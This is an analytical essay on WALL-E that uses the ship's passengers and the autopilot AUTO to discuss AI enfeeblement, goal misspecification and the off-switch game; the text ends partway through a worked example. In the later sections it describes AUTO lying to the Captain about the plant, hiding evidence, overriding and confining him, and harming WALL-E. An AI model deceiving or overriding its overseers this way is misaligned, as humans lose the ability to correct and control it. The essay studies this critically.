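# The passengers and the autopilot of WALL-E as an image of human enfeeblement by AI

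## What happens aboard the Axiom?

*WALL-E* is an animated science fiction film that Pixar made and Disney released in 2008. Andrew Stanton directed it and wrote the screenplay with Jim Reardon. Its hero is a small robot that compacts rubbish on an abandoned Earth, and much of the film is a love story between this robot and another. Living humans first appear more than a quarter of the way through the screenplay, as passengers on the Axiom, a starship the size of a city. Machines have fed, carried, dressed and entertained people there for 700 years, while an autopilot called AUTO steers the ship.

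Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might do serious harm and how to prevent it, use these passengers to illustrate enfeeblement. Enfeeblement is the loss of human strength, skill, judgement or purpose because machines do what people used to do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines it as people becoming physically or mentally weaker through the assistance or interference of AI systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the comparison with *WALL-E* in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he warned that people who no longer need to learn how to run their own civilisation would end up as passengers on an endless cruise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same comparison for people who hand one small decision after another to a machine. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications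 of AGI*, takes Russell's version of enfeeblement as a starting point.

*WALL-E* opened in the United States on 27 June 2008 and grossed $532.5 million worldwide on a budget of $180 million, according to The Numbers' *WALL-E (2008)*. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *The 81st Academy Awards* lists six nominations and a win for best animated feature. In 2021 the film joined the National Film Registry, the Library of Congress's list of films that matter to American culture or history (*Librarian of Congress adds 25 films to the National Film Registry*, 2021). A writer who mentions the people in *WALL-E* can therefore expect most readers to know what they look like, but it is easier to forget how they live and what exactly the machines do for them. The details and quotations below come from the published screenplay, and the wording may differ in the finished film.

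### A five-year cruise

When the story opens, rubbish covers the Earth. One corporation, Buy n Large, had come to run every part of life, from shops and restaurants to banks and transport, and its logo is still on everything. An old newspaper reports that the company's chief executive has declared a global emergency over the waste. The company planned to send people away and clean up while they were gone. Its solar-powered holographic billboards still run on the deserted planet, advertising daily starliner departures and the WALL-E robots that stay behind to compact the trash. Only one of those robots still works, and it repairs itself with parts from the others.

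The Axiom was the best ship of the fleet. Its advertisement offers a five-year cruise with an automated crew on call 24 hours a day. It presents the hover chair, a floating recliner, partly as a help to old people: "even Grandma can join the fun!" The next line is "There's no need to walk!", and nobody aboard walks by the time the story reaches the ship.

In his morning announcement, the Captain welcomes everybody to day 255,642 aboard the Axiom and adds that it is the 700th anniversary of the five-year cruise. Counting leap years, 255,642 days is 699.9 years, about four weeks short of 700. According to IMDb, the first captain's portrait shows his service beginning in 2105 and a companion short film sets the story in 2805, also 700 years apart. At ordinary human spacing, 700 years is some 25 generations, so no one now aboard chose the cruise or has seen Earth.

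WALL-E finds a seedling growing inside an old refrigerator and gives it to EVE, a probe that the Axiom has sent to look for plant life. EVE stores the plant and shuts down. When a rocket collects EVE, WALL-E clings to the hull until it reaches the ship. Once somebody places a living plant in a scanner called the holo-detector, the Axiom automatically sets course for Earth. But AUTO's assistant, a small robot called Gopher, steals the plant before the Captain sees it. WALL-E and EVE recover it and bring it to the Captain, who orders the ship home. Directive A113, a secret order from 2110, forbids the return, so AUTO refuses and locks the Captain in his quarters. The Captain uses a projected image of the plant to lure AUTO down, wrestles with it, and finally stands up and flips its switch to manual. On the deck below, passengers and robots pass the real plant along to the holo-detector. The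 Axiom jumps to Earth, the passengers walk out unsteadily, and the Captain starts teaching children to farm.

### A passenger's day

Everyone aboard travels lying back in a hover chair. The chairs follow lines that light up on the floor, and the ship's robots follow similar lines. Speakers in the headrest block the view to either side, and a holographic screen floats a few inches in front of the face. Passengers use a keypad on the armrest to choose a direction, order food, play games and, above all, chat. The screenplay describes their fingers as over-developed. Thousands of passengers fill the courtyards and concourses, under a dome that imitates the sky and has the Buy n Large logo on its artificial sun.

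The first two passengers WALL-E comes across are talking to each other on a video call, and neither has noticed that their chairs are floating side by side. One suggests going to the driving range to hit virtual golf balls into space. The other objects that they did that yesterday. When asked what he would like to do instead, he answers, "I don't know. Something."

The ship has dozens of themed restaurants, and every one of them serves its speciality in the same jumbo plastic cup. When the ship's computer announces that blue is the new red, passengers press a button and their jumpsuits change colour. Beautician robots groom people while recorded compliments play, and passengers by the pool clap their hands to open a robot umbrella. On its page about the film, Pixar describes the ship as "the last refuge of a consumer culture", and shopping seems to be the one habit of the old Earth that has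 survived intact. Passengers still make choices all day long, but those choices have very little effect on their lives.

A passenger called John mistakes WALL-E for a drinks robot, holds out his empty cup, leans too far and falls on the floor, where he flails "like an upside down turtle" and cannot get up. Two steward robots screen him off, direct traffic around him and tell him to stay where he is until a service robot comes. He calls for help, but the other passengers drive past. By its own standards the ship handles the accident well, because the robots arrive quickly and nobody runs him over. But no passenger nearby is able to lift him or even looks up, and he stays on the floor until WALL-E, who doesn't know the ship's procedures, puts him back in his chair.

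Passengers begin this life as toddlers. In the day care centre they sit motionless in hover rings, each watching a screen, while a nanny robot teaches them the alphabet: A is for Axiom, "your home sweet home", and B is for Buy n Large, "your very best friend". No human adult is present. The scene lasts only a few lines, but it comes closer than anything else aboard to Russell's worry about what one generation still bothers to teach the next.

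A passenger named Mary is riding the monorail and complaining to a friend about her disastrous holographic dates when WALL-E tries to squeeze past and breaks her headrest. Her chair short-circuits and the screen goes off. She looks around, according to the stage direction, as if she were seeing the world for the first time. When the monorail reaches the Lido Deck, a great plaza of pools, she says with delight, "I didn't know we had a pool!" Hundreds of passengers are lounging there under robot umbrellas, and only her screen had kept her from seeing it.

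That evening Mary is the only person on the observation deck looking at the stars. She bumps into John's chair, switches off his screen and makes him look too. Their hands touch by accident and they make eye contact, for the first time according to the screenplay. Later they splash each other in the pool after closing time, ignoring a lifeguard robot that forbids it, and John says that he, like Mary, didn't know the ship had a pool. The comic scene shows that some of the passengers' helplessness is easy to reverse. Although John's legs have really weakened, he needed only to have his screen turned off to discover the pool.

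### The Captain's work

The screenplay shows only one human aboard with a job, the Captain, and he has little to do. On the day EVE returns, he sleeps past noon. AUTO sets off an alarm to wake him, robots come out of the cabinets to massage, brush and dress him, and his bed folds into a hover chair that carries him up to the bridge. When he claps, a coffee maker rises from the console. To avoid the effort of reaching for the cup, he slowly tilts his chair forward until his hand gets to it.

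The Captain's first duty is the status report. He reads out mechanical systems, reactor core temperature, passenger count, the food buffet, the acidity of the jacuzzi, the atmosphere and the volume of laundry, and the ship's computer answers "unchanged" to each. Pixar sums up his duties as "checking and rechecking the ship's status". Nothing he hears calls for a decision. On this morning, a probe has found a plant for the first time in the ship's history. AUTO tries several times to report it, but the Captain waves the autopilot off because he puts protocol first.

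The captain's second duty is the morning announcements. He is upset to find that it is already 12:30 and he has missed them, and tells AUTO, "Honestly, it's the one thing I get to do on this ship." He turns a large dial to set the day back. The artificial sun reverses to sunrise, and the passengers' lunch cups turn into breakfast cups. He then announces, to passengers who look as bored as he does, that the weather is 72 degrees and sunny, as always, and that everyone gets a free anniversary cupcake in a cup. He starts to say how proud their forefathers would be, but trails off when he realises that the passengers are doing exactly what their forefathers did.

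Even the dial is not quite his. That night AUTO turns it from day to night without consulting anyone.

The Captain's ignorance goes beyond the controls. When the positive probe sets off a recorded message, the console delivers a printed manual on how to recolonise Earth. He reads the cover as "Operate... Manuel", takes Manuel for a name, and orders the book to relay its instructions. AUTO has to open the cover for him. He learns from the same message that the ship has a jogging track. When the plant turns out to be missing and the probe's finding looks like a false alarm, he is privately relieved. This doesn't quite fit Pixar's description of a man who longs for a break in his routine. Perhaps he is both bored with his life and frightened of changing it.

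The Captain's curiosity comes back quickly. WALL-E leaves a clump of dirt in his palm, and he asks the computer to analyse it. The word "earth" in the answer prompts him to look up Earth, the sea, farms and hoedowns until late in the evening. AUTO comes down through the ceiling, switches off the screen and wishes him good night. Although the Captain is nominally in command of the ship, he waits like a child up past bedtime until the autopilot has gone, then whispers to the computer to define "dancing".

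The film leaves out almost all of how people came to live like this. It shows the advertisement and the passengers, but no scene in between where anyone stops walking or gives up the controls. The nearest thing to a history is a wall of portraits in the Captain's cabin, one for each commander, with the years of service underneath. The first captains are ordinary men. Each later one is softer and rounder than his predecessor, and the stage direction describes the series as running "from human to gelatinous blob". AUTO is in the background of every picture. WALL-E passes the portraits early on, when they are little more than a joke about weight. The Captain looks at them properly only much later, during his quarrel with AUTO over going home, and notices that the autopilot stands a little closer to the captain's shoulder in each generation. He then looks over his own shoulder and sees AUTO right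 behind him.

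## Why are the passengers drawn as large, soft and helpless?

Many viewers in 2008 took the shapes in those portraits for a joke about obesity, but Stanton said he had arrived at them differently. For part of the production, the Axiom had no recognisable people aboard.

### From Gels to babies

In early versions of the story, the ship's passengers were Gels, green, see-through creatures who had no bones or legs and spoke gibberish. In one version they had a royal family, and WALL-E incited the ship's robots to rebel against them. The audience would have thought the Gels were aliens until the ending revealed that they were descended from humans. Seibold (2026) writes in *Pixar's Original WALL-E Ending Would Have Echoed Another Sci-Fi Classic* that the Gels would not have known this either. Stanton likened the twist to *Planet of the Apes* (1968), whose hero learns in the last scene that the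 planet he has landed on is Earth.

*Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* (2013), an essay in the journal *The Scholar & Feminist Online*, quotes a documentary from the film's DVD in which the crew explain how they created the Gels. They filled moulds with Jell-O, slapped it, filmed how it shook, and looked for voices with the same wobble. One of them calls the Gels "completely devolved, gelatinous, boneless, but still cute!"

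The Gels, an earlier version of the passengers, were hard to identify with. Viewers who had spent the first part of the film working out what the robots' beeps meant then had to work out the Gels' language too. Stanton told Capone, in *Andrew Stanton Gives Up the Goods on WALL-E and JOHN CARTER*, that the story "took a silly turn rather than a sci-fi turn" once it reached space. He said in Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on ‘Wall?E’* (2008) that about a year and a half in, he decided to make the humans big babies instead. The crew gave the Gels ears and noses, then legs and stubby fingers, until they were people again.

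Drawing the passengers as babies instead of jelly also let Stanton show them learning to stand. He liked the thought of humanity growing from infant to toddler and starting over. This idea appears when the Captain gets to his feet to switch AUTO off and when the passengers take their first wobbly steps on Earth.

The science came from James Hicks, a physiologist at the University of California, Irvine, who studies the hearts and lungs of animals such as alligators. According to UCI News' *‘WALL-E' and the professor*, the producers phoned a colleague of his who had advised on *Finding Nemo* in the autumn of 2005, and the colleague referred them to Hicks. He lectured the crew for more than two hours on what long weightlessness does to the human body, and concluded that after 700 years of it people would "look like blobs". In interviews, Stanton instead calls him "a NASA guy" and, in CinemaBlend's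 *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, John Hicks, an adviser to NASA. Hicks said that the producers had wanted somebody knowledgeable who could explain the subject simply, rather than the top expert in the field.

It isn't quite clear whether the advice about atrophy inspired the passengers' design or only confirmed it. In 2008 Stanton told several interviewers that the talk of atrophy had given him the idea. In a later interview, *Andrew Stanton Remembers When 'Nobody Wanted to Make' Wall-E*, he said the jelly people, "with fruit for eyes", came first and the research was a happy confirmation in 2006. The 2008 account is probably more reliable because he gave it closer to the events. If the later account is right, the crew used physiology to justify a design they already liked.

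### Bones, muscles and gravity

The film gives the physical cause of the passengers' condition in a single joke. In the recorded message that plays when a probe finds a plant, the chief executive of Buy n Large says microgravity may have caused "some slight bone loss" and recommends a few laps of the jogging track, and the Captain looks down at his tiny legs.

Microgravity, the near-weightlessness of orbit, weakens people. Bones and muscles stay strong by carrying loads. Without the load, muscles shrink and bones lose calcium, as Discover's *WALL-E’s Right* explained in comparing the passengers with astronauts. Hicks told the film-makers that bone density falls by 1 per cent a month and muscle mass by 2 per cent a week. Science Fiction Biology's *WALL-E* (2008) quotes a similar figure for bone loss, an average of 1 to 2 per cent of mass a month, from studies of crews who spent many months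 on the Russian space station Mir. It adds that blood volume can fall by 20 per cent and that fluid moves into the upper body and head. Astronauts exercise strenuously to limit these losses.

The executive recorded his message for people coming home from a five-year cruise. If the Mir rates held for five years, a passenger would lose between 45 and 70 per cent of their bone, so "slight" understates the loss. At Hicks's rate for muscle, they would lose about 65 per cent in the first year. Over 700 years, the same rates would leave no bone or muscle at all, so they can't continue unchanged. They come from adults who grew up on Earth and then spent months in orbit, and nobody has measured a person who grew up in orbit.

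The portraits have a further problem, which is that bone loss is not inherited. For every captain to be softer than the last, something else has to get worse from one generation to the next, such as how little the children move. Stanton tried to explain this with neoteny, a biologist's term for adults keeping juvenile features, which he had learned from the musician Peter Gabriel. He told Capone that a body that never has to plant a field or walk to the shop has no reason to develop past the baby stage. But a feature does not shrink through evolution merely because its owner has stopped needing it, and some 25 generations is a short time for natural selection to reshape a species. Stanton also called the idea a metaphor for growing up, and it works much better that way.

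The ship also appears to have gravity. When Hicks saw the finished film, he noticed that people fall off their chairs, and he supposed that the Axiom might have an artificial gravity device. Stanton told Christianity Today that engineers have not yet learned to simulate gravity perfectly, and that muscles waste if they get it slightly wrong. That could account for some of the passengers' weakness. But John falls onto the deck and cannot get up, so there is enough gravity to exercise anyone who walks around. The passengers are more likely weak because they don't walk. Hicks eventually told UCI News much the same, that their thin limbs and weight gain come from not being able to move around. Weightlessness alone would not explain their roundness, since it causes the loss of bone and muscle.

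The cause of the passengers' weakness matters to anyone who uses them to illustrate enfeeblement by AI. Their weakness is the kind AI writers have in mind only if they are weak from sitting and sit because machines do everything for them. If microgravity had ruined their legs, the robots would not be to blame. The film's spoken explanation is microgravity, but nearly every scene aboard the Axiom suggests that the chairs are the cause.

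### What Stanton said the passengers mean

Stanton gave nearly the same account of the passengers in his many 2008 interviews. He was making a love story about two robots, on the premise that "irrational love defeats life's programming". The robots are literally programmed, and he saw people as programmed too, by habits and routines that keep them from dealing with the person next to them. The passengers are people who have given in to those habits.

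When Christianity Today suggested that the film was about fat, lazy American consumers, its director, Andrew Stanton, answered that he had wanted to show people so consumed by distractions that they had lost touch with each other while sitting side by side. The film illustrates this with a video call between passengers in neighbouring chairs. Stanton told WORLD, a Christian magazine, that he had not meant to comment on obesity ("that wasn't it"). He had begun by asking what would happen if food and health care were taken care of and only a "perpetual vacation" remained. He thought relationships would become indirect and nobody would have a reason to grow up.

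He was less firm about technology. When Capone described couples at a concert busy with their BlackBerrys, Stanton broke in, "It's not going to happen; it's happening!" He joked about people who walk past the television six times looking for the remote control. Yet in the Movie Mom interview, which Disney supplied, he treated shopping and electronics as examples that any other habit could have replaced. In Response's *Hello WALL·E !*, he called the film a cautionary tale "about taking anything too far" and added that he was not wagging fingers.

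Stanton emphasized technology more in his later recollections. In *Andrew Stanton Remembers*, he compares his first day with an iPhone, about halfway through production, to his years as a smoker, and The Mary Sue reported that the rise of Apple and Amazon had inspired the film. The iPhone went on sale only a year before *WALL-E* opened, and in 2008 Stanton had talked about buses and public squares full of people in their own little worlds, so the phone probably strengthened an idea he already had. "I wasn't trying to predict the future," he said in SlashFilm's *WALL-E Director Andrew Stanton 'Wasn't Trying To Predict The Future'*, an interview for the film's 2022 release on disc. He said he only wanted a future believable enough that viewers would accept a robot left alone on Earth.

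By his own account, Stanton was worried mainly about people losing contact with each other, and almost as much about their losing purpose. He did not mean to satirize fat people, and warning about machines was not his main aim. He says very little about who runs the ship or whether the passengers could learn to run it, which are the questions that interest Russell.

### The fat body as a sign

Denying the intention did not settle how the image works. The journalist Daniel Engber criticised it in Slate's *Fat-E*, which appeared as critics were praising the film as social commentary. He objected to the metaphor that people have consumed too much, so their planet is sick and their bodies are fat. He argued that it only works for an audience that already believes fat people are weak-willed, lazy and stupid. The passengers fit that stereotype, as they can barely read, thrash about when they fall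 and never exercise.

Engber then disputed the metaphor's factual basis. He wrote that differences in DNA account for as much as 80 per cent of the variation in human body weight, and that there is little reason to think most people can escape obesity by dieting. He added that obesity in the United States is most common among the poorest, who consume less than people who are thin and rich. He ended by describing a fat viewer who walks up the aisle after the film while the rest of the audience stares at her.

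Grist, an environmental magazine, replied that Engber had misread the genetics. The 80 per cent figure applies to differences in weight between people living in the same environment, such as neighbours with the same food and streets. Genes change too slowly to explain why a whole population has grown heavier within a few decades. Grist was right, and the point fits the Axiom, where everyone shares one environment and everyone is large. Grist also held that farming, ecological damage and obesity are closely linked. But neither point answers Engber's main complaint, because a food system can make people fatter without making them stupid or idle, and the film presents fatness, stupidity and idleness together.

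Stanton offered a stronger defence when he told Christianity Today that he saw the passengers as "victims of this system". The screenplay mostly supports this. The passengers are friendly, they were born into the chairs, and two of them become aware of their surroundings as soon as their screens go off. Stanton also told CinemaBlend that he had pulled back from the Jell-O version partly because he did not want to offend. When some filmgoers complained that the film ridiculed obese people, Disney and Pixar asked Hicks to respond, and he explained that the passengers' bodies were simply the result of not moving.

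*Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* is awkward for this defence because it mainly criticises explanations that blame the system. Public health researchers call an environment "obesogenic" when it encourages weight gain, for example through cheap soft drinks or streets without pavements. Such accounts are kinder than blaming individuals, but the essay objects that they still treat fat as the opposite of life and health, and that they license governments to step in and save fat people from themselves. It groups *WALL-E* with these accounts. On the Axiom, the robots are lively while the humans are like things, and fat "represents modernity gone awry" even if the passengers aren't to blame for their size.

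The screenplay's wording supports the critics more than Stanton's interviews do. It introduces the crowd as "the most extreme form of couch potatoes", a phrase from satire rather than space medicine. The captains' portraits run from "human" to "blob", as though the last in the row were no longer human. Stanton admitted to Capone that he knew he was "skirting into the same territory" as the obesity issue, and that everybody's first reaction was to recognise people of today. Even an admiring review, Wrong Questions' *Wall-E* (2008), opened by regretting the film's "rampant fat-phobia". It seems fair to say that Stanton did not set out to mock fat people but still used an existing contempt for them, which made the joke work quickly.

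The association between fatness and environmental harm persisted after the film's release. In *Challenging Anti-Fatness amid the Climate Crisis* (2025), the philosophers Mehl and Tubig criticised the belief that fat people do more damage to the climate because they consume more. They argue that this belief rests on mistaken assumptions, blames people who already face discrimination, and harms communities of colour most. Their subject is environmental ethics, but the belief they describe is close to the metaphor Engber found in *WALL-E*.

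### Chairs and standing up

A separate objection is that the film presents reliance on a mobility aid as decline. Sci-fi Interfaces' *The Hover Chair*, a design critique, calls the chair a universal wheelchair and points out that in the advertising only an elderly relative and a few people at rest use one, while more active passengers move around them. By WALL-E's time, the chair has become the clearest sign of the passengers' decline, and they recover by getting out of it.

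*Disney and Disability* (Holcomb and Latham-Mintus, 2022) examined 20 animated films that Disney and Pixar released between 2008 and 2018. All of them portrayed disability, and the portrayals were overwhelmingly traditional. Nine films made disabled characters objects of ridicule. Eleven presented them as pitiable or as "supercripples", people admired for overcoming an impairment. Twelve used disability as a marker of evil or old age. Only three showed disability as an ordinary or positive difference, and none treated it as a matter of civil rights.

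These categories fit the Axiom uncomfortably well. John is briefly an object of ridicule as he lies on his back, waving his limbs. The Captain becomes a hero when he stands, although he saves the ship by deciding to go home and using a switch. A viewer who uses a wheelchair could reasonably ask why he had to be on his feet to do that. A chair lets many people leave the house, go to work and take charge of things, but no character in *WALL-E* uses one that way.

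A defender of the film can answer that the passengers are not disabled in the usual sense. They could have walked if they had been raised to, and the film objects to a company that put healthy children in chairs for life. This is a good answer for the plot but a weaker one for the image, because the scenes give viewers no way to tell a chair that someone needs from one that someone has been persuaded to use. Sci-fi Interfaces suggests a hover chair that holds its user upright, so that people who cannot stand could still play tennis or holographic golf. This redesign would have made the difference visible, because it adds to what its users can do, while the Axiom's chairs do what passengers could have done for themselves.

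### The bodily image in writing about AI

That difference between the two chairs is useful to people writing about AI, but they usually blur it when they refer to the film. Screen readers and powered wheelchairs do for people what they cannot do themselves, and usually leave them with more control over their lives. An argument about enfeeblement that treats all reliance on machines as decay would wrongly include these devices. It should cover only reliance that deprives people of an ability or a say they would otherwise have had.

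ARCHES includes physical weakness in its definition of enfeeblement, so the passengers' bodies are partly relevant. But Russell's warning is about people who no longer know how to run their civilisation, and that does not depend on their weight or whether they can walk. A reader who hears "like the people in *WALL-E*" will probably picture the bodies first. Some of the reader's alarm may then be distaste for fat or disabled people, which is a bad reason to accept a claim about AI. The image may also lead people to overlook the enfeeblement Russell describes. An office full of slim, busy employees, none of whom can check the work their software produces, is closer to his worry than a large man in a recliner who can.

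Stanton had an excuse that these writers lack for showing lost judgement as physical helplessness, because he was making a film with little dialogue. He said he chose rubbish for WALL-E's job because even a small child understands it at a glance. A body that can't stand up is just as easy to understand, whereas lost judgement is hard to draw. A writer can describe it in a sentence or two. The Captain's struggle with the manual would make the same point if he were thin and on his feet.

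## Why does AUTO refuse to take the ship home?

AUTO starts working against the return before the Captain is awake. When Gopher delivers EVE to the bridge, AUTO detects the plant inside her, and the code "A113" flashes on its lens. The two robots exchange electronic signals. After Gopher steals the plant, AUTO tells the Captain that EVE "contains no specimen" and has a faulty memory. Gopher later puts the plant into an escape pod and launches it with a self-destruct timer running. The screenplay never shows AUTO ordering the theft, but the scene is hard to read any other way. AUTO has to refuse openly only because WALL-E and EVE get the plant back.

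### The quarrel over the plant

EVE brings the plant to the Captain's cabin that night. The Captain plays the probe's recordings of Earth, hoping to see the blue sky and grass he has been researching all evening, but they show rubbish and bare ground. For a moment he gives up. Then he waters the wilting plant, reflects that it only needed someone to look after it, and decides that people have to go back. So he has seen evidence both for and against going home, though he hardly weighs it.

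The Captain calls AUTO down and tells it to start the holo-detector. AUTO replies that this is not necessary and asks him for the plant. When the Captain goes to do it himself, AUTO drops through the ceiling in front of the lift, insists on having the plant, and finally says, "Sir, we cannot go home." It says the reason is classified. The Captain objects that nobody keeps secrets from the captain and orders AUTO to tell him. After a pause, AUTO answers "Aye-aye, sir" and plays a recording labelled for autopilots only.

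In the recording, the chief executive of Buy n Large looks haggard and wears an oxygen vest. He announces that the clean-up has failed, that rising toxicity has made life on Earth unsustainable, and that the company is cancelling Operation Recolonize, its plan to bring everyone back. He says "it'll just be easier if everyone remains in space", then issues Directive A113, pulls on a gas mask and runs.

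The Captain asks the computer for the date of the message, which is 2110. He argues that things have changed in nearly 700 years and that the living plant proves the executive was wrong. AUTO answers, "Irrelevant, Captain." The Captain shouts that he can't sit and do nothing, and that nothing is all anyone aboard has ever done. AUTO tells him that he will survive on the Axiom. When he replies that he wants to live, AUTO answers, "Must follow my directive."

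The Captain then explicitly orders the ship home, and AUTO stops arguing. It summons Gopher, who snatches the plant and throws it down the rubbish chute. WALL-E is climbing up the chute and emerges with the plant, so AUTO electrocutes him. Once WALL-E and EVE are both at the bottom of the chute, AUTO cuts off communications, confines the Captain to his quarters and turns out the lights.

### What A113 says

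The executive orders the autopilots: "Go to full autopilot. Take control of everything! And do not return to Earth!" He calls this an override directive and repeats the last part. He sets no end date or condition for returning, and he names nobody who could withdraw the order. Earlier in the message he gives the toxicity as his reason, but he does not make it part of the order. If he had told the autopilots to stay away while the air was poisonous, the plant would have been evidence about whether the order still applied.

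Some writers add an exception to A113. *Human crisis*, an essay on Emory University's blog site, quotes the order as forbidding a return "unless, sometime in the near future, life is proven sustainable", and blames AUTO for misreading an ambiguous command. The screenplay contains neither the exception nor the misreading. The essay also dates AUTO's creation to 2110, but the advertisement for the original cruise promises an autopilot, and the message of 2110 addresses autopilots that are already flying. An exception would make the refusal more puzzling, since AUTO would have had to consider whether a living plant met it. The essay has a stronger case when it complains that a single company executive settled the future of humanity in secret, without public say or oversight.

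A113 cancelled the plan to return, but nobody dismantled the equipment for it. The congratulatory recording still plays, the manual still slides out of the console, and the holo-detector will still set course for Earth by itself. The probes still fly too. AUTO refers to "the annual reconnaissance", so if one expedition left each year between 2110 and 2805, the Axiom sent nearly 700 to look for something AUTO had orders to disregard. After the plant has disappeared, AUTO even reports the positive result to the Captain and wakes EVE to present it.

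The screenplay does not explain why AUTO keeps sending probes. My best guess is that it carries out each standing instruction separately, and nobody told it to stop sending them. An autopilot scheming to keep people in space could have used its control of everything to cancel the flights centuries earlier. A blog post called *A festive muse on the central alignment problem of WALL-E* raises the darker possibility that earlier probes also found plants and AUTO suppressed the news. Nothing in the screenplay supports this. The Captain says that no probe has ever come back positive, but he probably wouldn't know if one had, because his information comes through AUTO.

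### Obedience, rank and certainty

The simplest explanation of the refusal is that AUTO is obeying an outdated order. AUTO itself cites its orders and its directive. On this view, the fault lies with people, now dead for centuries, who gave a permanent order for a temporary problem. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues more generally that the most dangerous AI is one that "obeys too well". It uses the example of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills members of its crew to protect its mission. Its real examples include trading programs that set off a sudden market crash while pursuing speed and profit as their owners intended.

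But the Captain also gives orders, and AUTO obeys some of them. It shows him a secret recording because he orders it to, then refuses his order to take the ship home. Obedience alone can't explain the difference, so AUTO must also have some way of deciding whose order takes priority.

*A festive muse* suggests a military chain of command. The Captain is the highest authority on the ship, but whoever commands the fleet outranks him, and that commander's last order was A113. This fits the scene well, since the executive bypassed the captains, sent his message to the autopilots, and called it an override. AUTO still calls the Captain "sir" and carries out his wishes unless they conflict with the directive. The chain of command may also explain why AUTO reveals the secret, since A113 itself does not mention secrecy, although the label on the recording does.

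This chain is weak because nobody is left at the top. An officer who receives surprising news can report it upwards and ask whether the order still stands. AUTO has had no one to ask for almost 700 years, and it does not treat the Captain as the executive's successor. *A festive muse* attributes this to designers who never planned for a change of leadership. The post also offers a kinder reading of AUTO, in which it faithfully serves a corporation whose interests had already diverged from humanity's before the ship left. AUTO would then be an example of value lock-in, where machines that do not age keep one period's priorities in force permanently.

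Rank explains why the Captain cannot change AUTO's mind, but not why the plant can't. A fixed objective, meaning a goal that AUTO treats as certain and complete whatever it later learns, would explain that. The best evidence for one is AUTO's reply that the plant is "irrelevant." AUTO does not dispute that the plant is alive or say that the air is still toxic. Nor does it argue for caution, although it had good grounds to. One seedling from inside an old refrigerator does not prove that thousands of people can live on Earth, EVE's recordings show a wasteland, and the Axiom has kept everybody alive for seven centuries. By AUTO's reasoning, a forest would be just as irrelevant as a seedling. Its remark about surviving on the Axiom comes nearest to a reason, but AUTO then returns to the directive.

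Suppose a successor to the executive had called the Axiom from Earth and withdrawn A113. A loyal AUTO would have turned the ship round, whereas an AUTO with the fixed objective of keeping away from Earth would have ignored the call. No such message arrives in the film, so we can't tell which kind of AUTO this is. I think loyalty is slightly more likely, because AUTO keeps citing its orders. Its fixed objective would then be to follow the highest-ranking order, whatever that was. A loyal AUTO would also be easier to repair, because a human with enough authority could have corrected it.

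### Did AUTO learn the wrong goal?

*A festive muse* also says that AUTO's behaviour looks "a bit like" goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training, then competently pursues that goal in a new setting where it produces bad behaviour. For example, a cleaning robot trained in houses where everything on the floor is rubbish might learn to throw away whatever is on the floor. Nobody would notice until it came to a house with a toddler's toys on the floor. The robot would still be working as skilfully as it did in training, but it would have learned a different goal from the one its trainers had in mind, and both goals would have led to the same behaviour in the training houses.

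The blog post treats the years before A113 as AUTO's training and the centuries afterwards as its deployment. Obeying the captain and obeying the company led to the same actions in the early years but not after 2110. But AUTO doesn't learn anything in the screenplay. The executive gives it a goal in plain words, and it does what the words say. When the wording of a goal leaves out something people wanted, such as a way back, the mistake is usually called misspecification, which fits A113 better. AUTO could have learned from its early service to rank the company above the captain, but nothing in the film shows how its makers built it.

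The comparison is more useful for understanding the people watching AUTO. Every captain since 2110 saw AUTO do as he asked. Their requests never involved going home, so AUTO's good behaviour could not show them which of two goals it had. The present Captain finds out within minutes of giving the first order on which the goals differ.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers a small mathematical model of what a better autopilot would have done. It starts from an old worry that a machine with a goal will resist being turned off, even if nobody gives it an instinct to survive. In the words of Russell, one of the four authors, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The four researchers asked what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

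In the model, a robot is considering a plan that affects a human. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but does not know for certain how good the plan is. It has three choices. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the human, which includes disabling the off switch. It can turn itself off, which the model values at 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. This last choice is deference, which means that a machine lets a human decide, even when the human overrules it.

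Suppose the robot thinks that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth -10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and turning itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and she can tell a good plan from a bad one, she will let the plan go ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The gain comes from the human's knowledge, which reaches the robot through her decision.

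Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot sees some chance that the plan is good and some chance that it is bad. A robot that is highly confident in its plan still gains by waiting, though it gains less, and a robot that is completely certain gains nothing. Waiting is then as good as acting only if the human makes no mistakes, because any mistake would spoil something the robot already knows to be right.

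The human's choice also has to depend on how good the plan is. If she presses the switch at random, like a lightning strike, it tells the robot nothing, and waiting never beats the better of the other two options. The authors work out the case in which the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

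Here E[π′] is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises as the plan gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to the truth. The second term is the loss from being overruled, which grows with the strength of the robot's opinion.

A designer can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that this loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. Later papers loosened the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*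 (2025) proves that when the human reasons imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

### The game aboard the Axiom

Invented numbers can illustrate how the game applies to AUTO. Let p be AUTO's estimate of the chance that returning to Earth would be good for the passengers, and let e be the chance that the Captain judges wrongly, whether returning would be good or bad. A good return has a value of 100, a bad return has a value of −100, and staying in space has a value of 0.

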